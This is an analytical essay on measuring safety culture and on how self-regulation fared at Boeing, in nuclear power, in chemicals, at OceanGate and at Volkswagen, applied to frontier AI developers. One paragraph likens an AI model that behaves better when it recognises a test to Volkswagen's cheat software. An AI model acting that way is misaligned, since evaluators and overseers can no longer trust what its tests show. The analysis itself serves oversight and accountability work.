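Managers may sincerely describe a culture that their staff don't recognise. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review of safety at the company by an expert panel. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, looked at seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and met employees at six sites.

The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures followed the international framework for managing safety, yet many employees couldn't explain their own part in them. Employees also doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit whose engineers certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf, so that managers had fewer opportunities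 to pressure them. The panel thought this was an improvement, but managers could still retaliate through pay or the order of layoffs.

Boeing had seen signs of trouble almost two years before the first 737 MAX crash. In a company survey in November 2016, while Boeing was certifying the plane, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress got the results from a whistleblower in 2019.

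The gap between managers' and staff's answers to a safety survey is a useful measurement. Suppose 90% of a developer's executives agree that anyone can delay a release over a safety concern, but only 50% of its engineers do. An outsider can see that one of the groups is mistaken without knowing the "right" level of agreement. The engineers' answers are especially important because they would have to ask for the delay. The comparison depends on both groups answering honestly, so someone other than their managers should run the survey.

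### What outsiders know about AI developers

No independent staff survey of safety culture at a frontier AI developer appears to have been public by early December 2026. The closest substitute in the ratings is to score what companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores "risk culture" and "speak-up culture", and xAI's results show how little such scores can establish. xAI got 50% for risk culture, largely because its framework mentions employee surveys, but those surveys are about how employees expect AI to develop, such as future benchmark results. It also got 75% for speak-up culture because it promises that staff can report breaches anonymously and without retaliation. That score doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever done so.

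Public evidence from staff is more revealing, but it is patchy. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked companies to provide anonymous reporting channels and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which is some evidence of fear, though four people are too few to represent the whole company.

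Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned a month before the letter. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew the company well, and his complaint that his team had struggled to get computing power was specific enough to investigate. But he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. Critics who leave also attract far more attention than satisfied employees who stay. If 300 people leave a company of 3,000 in a year and three of them publish warnings, an outsider has heard from 1% of those who left and nobody who stayed.

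Agreements that forbid criticism make silence even harder to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign such an agreement. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice once it became public. Before then, a low number of public complaints about OpenAI would have been almost no evidence of a good culture. The recent dismissals at OpenAI could have a similar effect if former colleagues are now afraid to speak, as one of the dismissed researchers says.

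The share of resources that a company gives to safety seems more objective. In July 2023, OpenAI promised Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to that amount and turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. An auditor could have determined from the company's allocation records whether it kept the promise, because the promise included a number and OpenAI must have recorded who used its chips.

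The time a company takes to disclose an incident is also informative, but it depends on whether the count starts when the incident began or when the company discovered it. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in ten days after the attack began. Anthropic might have disclosed its overlooked January break-in soon after finding it in August, but that would still be more than seven months after the break-in. A company that never searched its records could appear to have no delays.

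### What would happen if somebody kept score

Once a number affects someone's pay or reputation, people find ways to improve the number, which economists call Goodhart's law. A factory that rewards its workers for an accident-free month, for example, may get fewer reports without having fewer accidents. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that employees may fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus.

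AI developers could do the same with most of the obvious indicators:

| Indicator | What an outsider could verify | How a company could improve its score without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letters and resignations | Who signed or left, and what they said publicly | Pay people to leave quietly |
| Reports through internal channels | Whether a channel exists; with access, what happened to each report | Encourage trivial reports, or discourage serious ones |
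| Protection from retaliation | The wording of exit agreements; with access, what happened to people who spoke up | Wait a few months, then give another reason for a dismissal |
| Share of resources given to safety | With access, computing and payroll records | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| Time from incident to disclosure | The public notice and the victim's records | Start the clock late, or classify fewer events as incidents |
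| Staff survey | The result, if an outsider chooses the sample and collects the answers | Hint to staff that a bad score will hurt the company |

It would be particularly easy to relabel commercial work as safety research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces misuse, but it also makes the product easier to sell to businesses. If a developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and reclassifies another 10% that it already uses for training refusals, its reported safety share triples without any change in the work. An auditor would need a fixed list of what counts as safety research before seeing the figures.

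Surveys have an extra weakness in AI because many employees own shares in their company. Someone with $2 million in shares may hesitate to give even an anonymous answer that could end up in a headline. Anonymity is also harder to protect in small teams. If only six people run a developer's monitoring, a manager could probably guess who wrote an angry comment. A surveyor could reduce both problems by publishing only company-wide results and giving the board more detailed results only for larger groups.

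Report counts are also hard to interpret. A rise in internal reports may mean that people trust the channel, while a rise in complaints to a regulator may mean that they have stopped trusting it, which is how Morrow and colleagues interpret the nuclear figures. California's SB 53 will help a little with tracking outside complaints, because from 2027 the state's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about reports from AI developers' employees. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But its protections mainly cover staff whose job is to manage catastrophic risk, so an engineer in another department who notices a disabled monitor may not qualify.

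Managers' responses to warnings are harder to fake than the number of warnings. An auditor with access could select 40 safety concerns from the past year at random and check how long each decision took, who made it, and whether the company delayed anything as a result. The auditor should take some of the 40 from staff messages, because a company could keep awkward concerns out of its official log. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could try to establish whether and when researchers had raised the monitoring gaps that the company admitted after the July attack, and who decided to put off fixing them.

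Retaliation also leaves traces. Suppose 20 people at a developer raised serious concerns and ten left within a year, while only 10% of colleagues in similar jobs did. At that rate, about two of the 20 would have left. The company would have to explain the difference, though the explanation might be innocent.

America's nuclear regulator does something similar with its inspections. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have serious corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel. The regulator then made it easier for inspectors to detect weak safety cultures, as NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* describes. When inspectors find a fault, they can record an underlying cause, such as poor control of work or a failure to fix known problems, rather than trying to score what people believe. If at least four faults in a year share the same cause, and the regulator doubts that the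 plant is doing enough about it, it treats them as a wider problem. In the nuclear survey, plants with lower culture scores had more of these findings in the same year (a correlation of −0.39), so the two methods partly agree. A year later, the correlation was too weak to be statistically significant.

An auditor of AI developers could copy this approach. Suppose over a year an auditor finds a test nobody ran, an alert nobody read, a model in use without approval and a safeguard someone switched off. Records can prove each of these breaches. If the team was rushing to meet a launch date all four times, the auditor also has evidence about culture. The company could dispute the cause, since assigning one takes judgement, but it would have to explain four specific events. The method works only if the auditor stays long enough to find several faults and has enough access to ask why each one happened.

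## How self-regulation has fared in other hazardous industries

The federal regulator inspects American nuclear plants, but the utilities also inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO is probably the best example defenders of self-regulation have. In the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with transforming the safety of the country's reactors. The title refers to the utilities' fear that an accident at the worst plant could close all the others.

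### How nuclear operators police one another

INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant in five steps:

1. **Inspection.** A team visits each plant about every two years. In 2011 INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Some of the inspectors work at other plants, so they know which shortcuts tempt an operator, and they take good ideas home with them.
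2. **Grading.** INPO gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grade and the report confidential, which lets staff speak freely and inspectors write bluntly.
3. **Embarrassment.** Chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, where they see one another's grades. An executive with a bad grade sits among people whose businesses his plant could ruin. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, the chairman of a large power company, who said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant, Cook in Michigan, but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.
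4. **Money.** James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists insurance rates among the things that hold plants to account. The utilities own a mutual insurer, which takes INPO's grades into account. Under federal law, the owner of every reactor may also have to contribute after a serious accident at any of them, now up to more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the federal regulator, calls this a "suicide pact".
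5. **The regulator.** If a utility still won't improve, INPO can take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close the plant. By 2000 it had done so twice, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order, according to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

The first four steps didn't always work without the fifth. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

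Safety at American nuclear plants improved. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. Economists Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with banking, give part of the credit to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, because it monitors plants closely and gives them strong incentives to reduce risk. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its rules at the same time, and every nuclear utility had joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members.

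### The hole at Davis-Besse

INPO didn't prevent the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Cracks in metal parts let cooling water seep onto the lid of the reactor vessel, where it evaporated and left boric acid behind. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the acid ate a hole about 4 by 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep through the lid's carbon steel. That left only a thin stainless steel liner to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

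Workers found the hole in early 2002, but the commission's investigators concluded that there had been signs of corrosion since at least 1998. On its usual schedule, INPO would have inspected the plant about twice in that time.

Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argued that such cases show INPO's enforcement failing. INPO's standards are higher than the commission's, so a plant falls below INPO's first. If INPO could make plants improve, none should break the commission's rules. His examples included long shutdowns at Davis-Besse and at Cook, the plant that Morris's company owned. These cases are good evidence that INPO sometimes fails, but they can't show how often, because nobody hears about the plants that INPO got to improve in time.

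The federal regulator did no better. In autumn 2001, its inspectors drafted an emergency order to close Davis-Besse for an inspection. Senior officials delayed issuing it, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had misled the regulator about the reactor's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million.

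Afterwards INPO told the utilities in a report that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that the rest of the industry might have the same problem. The public learned of this only because somebody leaked the report to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). INPO might have written less frankly for publication, but people living near other plants had no way to find out whether the warning applied to theirs.

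Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. Scientific American's *Safety First* listed several obstacles: rigs vary more than reactors do, companies that inspect one another may need an exemption from antitrust law, and the American Petroleum Institute, which set the industry's safety standards, also lobbied for it. In 2011 the industry created a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the institute.

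### What Responsible Care did to pollution

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded by requiring all its members to join a programme called Responsible Care.

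The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. A member had to work on reducing waste, for example, but could decide for itself how much to cut. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

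King and Lenox studied whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that plants had to file with the government by law. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

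Members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. A second analysis, which compared each company only with itself over time, found no significant difference, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half, and after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace.

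King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded poor performers from pressure, because outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad when both could point to the same programme.

Dirty companies may have joined Responsible Care because they needed help, in which case their slow progress doesn't show that the programme failed. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies joined. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

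The method relies partly on companies joining the programme on behalf of all their plants. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of political pressure in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana is then in the programme too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Researchers can compare that plant with similar ones whose owners stayed out.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to between three and four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found that air pollution relative to plant size rose by 7–9%, but only in some versions of the analysis. Neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

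In 2002 the association said that it had replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an independent third party. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported preliminary results showing that members' emissions fell after 2005 compared with those of other plants. But members remained dirtier throughout, and their emissions didn't start declining any faster than other plants'. Outside certification may therefore have helped a little. The certifiers assessed how a company managed its environmental work, so a company didn't need low emissions to pass. A certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 would similarly assess how a company manages its AI work.

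### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers do much of its checking because it doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who approved its designs on the agency's behalf. Flying became far safer under this arrangement, so delegation can work.

Self-regulation failed with the 737 MAX because Boeing didn't fully share important facts with the FAA. The plane had new software called MCAS, which could automatically push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. In Boeing's original safety analysis, MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees but didn't submit certification documents to the FAA explaining the change. The agency's test pilots knew about the change, but key engineers responsible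 for certification did not.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that several of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the test, but found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

False sensor readings activated MCAS, a part of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, before both of the plane's fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the plane might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

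In 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees could act on its behalf. The internal teams that AI developers promised under the White House accord have a similar weakness, because they report to the company's board and have no duty to the government.

### OceanGate and the limits of peer pressure

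Submersible operators usually have an independent classification society, such as the American Bureau of Shipping or DNV, check a vessel's design and inspect its construction. About ten submersibles in the world could dive as deep as the wreck of the Titanic, and only OceanGate's Titan had not been certified by such a society, Will Kohnen told Marine Technology News. Kohnen chaired the submersibles committee of the Marine Technology Society, a professional association.

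In March 2018, members of a Marine Technology Society committee drafted a letter to Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive. They warned that Rush's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and hurt everyone in the industry (Marine Technology Society, 2018). OceanGate's marketing claimed that Titan would meet or exceed DNV's standards, but the company apparently did not intend to follow DNV's rules. The members asked Rush to at least let DNV or the American Bureau of Shipping witness tests of a prototype.

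The committee never signed or formally sent the letter, though one member showed OceanGate a draft. Rush and the committee's chairman discussed it and agreed to disagree, according to the Marine Technology Society's *Message from MTS Leadership*. The society pointed out that it doesn't regulate anyone.

In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate defended its choice not to have its submersible Titan classed. The company argued that explaining every innovation to an outside body before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation", and that most accidents at sea come from operators' mistakes. Some AI developers now make the first argument about regulators. Classification is slow for a new design, and it can't make a crew follow its own procedures. But Titan needed outside testing more than an ordinary submersible did, because its hull was made of carbon fibre, a material with little history at the depths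 it dived to.

Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and four others. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the disaster was preventable and resulted mainly from OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice. An earlier hull had cracked in 2019. The engineering director refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition and lost his job shortly afterwards.

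OceanGate had safety norms. Its manual called for a director of safety, but the investigators couldn't identify anyone who held the post. Three serious safety problems, or "strikes", were supposed to cancel a dive, but the investigators found no dive that OceanGate had cancelled under this rule. The maintenance records listed 12 incident reports, but the company couldn't find any of them. An inspector could have found most of these problems without knowing anything about carbon fibre.

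The government also missed a chance to act. A former OceanGate employee filed a whistleblower complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 2018, but the agency didn't investigate in time or coordinate properly with the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard's investigators thought earlier intervention might have made the company comply with the rules or abandon the Titanic dives. According to The Maritime Executive, the National Transportation Safety Board found that current regulations and voluntary guidance had "enabled" OceanGate to operate unsafely.

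Rush's peers warned him of the danger but had no way to stop him. A body with INPO's powers could have raised his insurance costs or called in a regulator. AI developers that join a voluntary standard have as little power over a developer that stays out as Kohnen's committee had over OceanGate.

### Volkswagen's test and the open road

American regulators relied mainly on laboratory tests of cars' emissions, with the wheels on rollers and a driving pattern that carmakers knew in advance. The carmakers ran most of these tests themselves. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected when a car was being tested, from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and fully switched on the emission controls only during the test.

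The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens, which had both passed in the laboratory, emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The researchers published the results in 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating.

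Publishing the emissions results was not enough to make Volkswagen admit cheating. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair, but California's regulator retested them and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

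An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test creates the same problem for evaluators, even if no engineer planned it. Logs of what the model does in ordinary use are the closest equivalent to a road test. But while anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it, outsiders can't see the logs of a model used only by employees unless the developer lets them.

### The boiler owners' associations

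Voluntary inspection did better in nineteenth-century Germany. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing one person. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this association as the beginning of the first TÜV.

Boiler owners had good reasons to let their associations' inspectors in. A bad boiler could destroy its owner's factory, and the association that inspected it also paid for the damage. German states later began to accept the associations' inspections in place of official ones, so an owner who left an association would have to deal with a government inspector. Inspectors also had something physical to measure, because they could test a boiler under pressure and check its valves.

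The TÜV associations went on to inspect cars, lifts and much else, but TÜV Rheinland later missed the industrial silicone in PIP's breast implants.

### When self-regulation held

King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, says that effective self-regulation programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They also assess compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for changing the rules. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

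A handful of cases can't prove which conditions are necessary, but INPO and the boiler associations had most of the ones in this table, while the failures lacked at least one:

| Condition | Other industries | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | INPO had 26 utilities in 2011. Responsible Care had 130 to 160 members in an industry of about 1,500 companies. | Largely met in the United States, with about five frontier developers, but not worldwide. |
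| Shared exposure | Reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. Chemical companies shared only a reputation. | Developers share a reputation and the risk of stricter laws, but no liability. |
| Agreed measures | Boiler inspectors could test for pressure, and INPO can count unplanned shutdowns. Responsible Care set no targets for results. | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Auditors could count some breaches of conduct. |
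| Sanctions | INPO's grades affect insurance costs. Responsible Care had expelled nobody by 2000. | The White House accord has no penalties. Developers can face fines or lawsuits under some laws. |
| A regulator behind | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. OceanGate escaped effective regulation. | The EU's AI Office and some states have powers. The FRONTIER Act would add a federal emergency power but hasn't passed. |
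| Facts that reach outsiders | Researchers could test Volkswagens on the road. The FAA depended on what Boeing told it. | Outsiders can test public models, but need permission to see internal ones. |

Of these conditions, AI developers best meet the one that an industry have few firms. Five companies can easily meet, and each would notice if another were absent. They could change some of the other conditions themselves, for example by setting up a mutual insurer that charged more to members with bad audits, or by agreeing on what counts as an incident and sending every report to the same outside body. Neither idea has been carried out so far, and the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would start without government oversight.

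### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When nuclear utilities founded INPO, they faced little of the competition that Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Most had a regional monopoly, and state regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but it didn't lose customers to another utility.

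Competition also makes peer inspection harder in AI. An engineer from one nuclear plant can inspect another without learning much that would hurt its owner, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks reading Anthropic's training code would learn things worth billions of dollars. The AI industry would probably have to rely on independent evaluators instead, who may know less about how the work is done than a competitor's staff.

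Reactors also change slowly. INPO can inspect a plant every two years because the plant will still have the same reactor at the next visit, and lessons from one site often apply to others of the same design. An AI developer may release several generations of models between two such inspections. An inspection of how the company makes decisions would stay useful longer than an inspection of any one model.

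A regulator's strongest sanction, an order to shut down, may also be weaker in AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor, and nobody can steal it or run a copy in another country. If a thief copied the files of a dangerous model, or the developer had already published them, an order to the developer wouldn't stop others from using the model.

The boiler associations, INPO and Responsible Care each began after an accident. Factory boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn from the wreckage, and each explosion did only local damage. Koivula and Tlaie argue that waiting for a first disaster is too dangerous with AI. The Hugging Face break-in could in principle serve as a warning without a disaster, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, since that accident also caused no immediate deaths. But Three Mile Island wrecked a nearly new reactor and made every utility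 fear for its own plants, whereas the Hugging Face break-in did very little harm to OpenAI's competitors.
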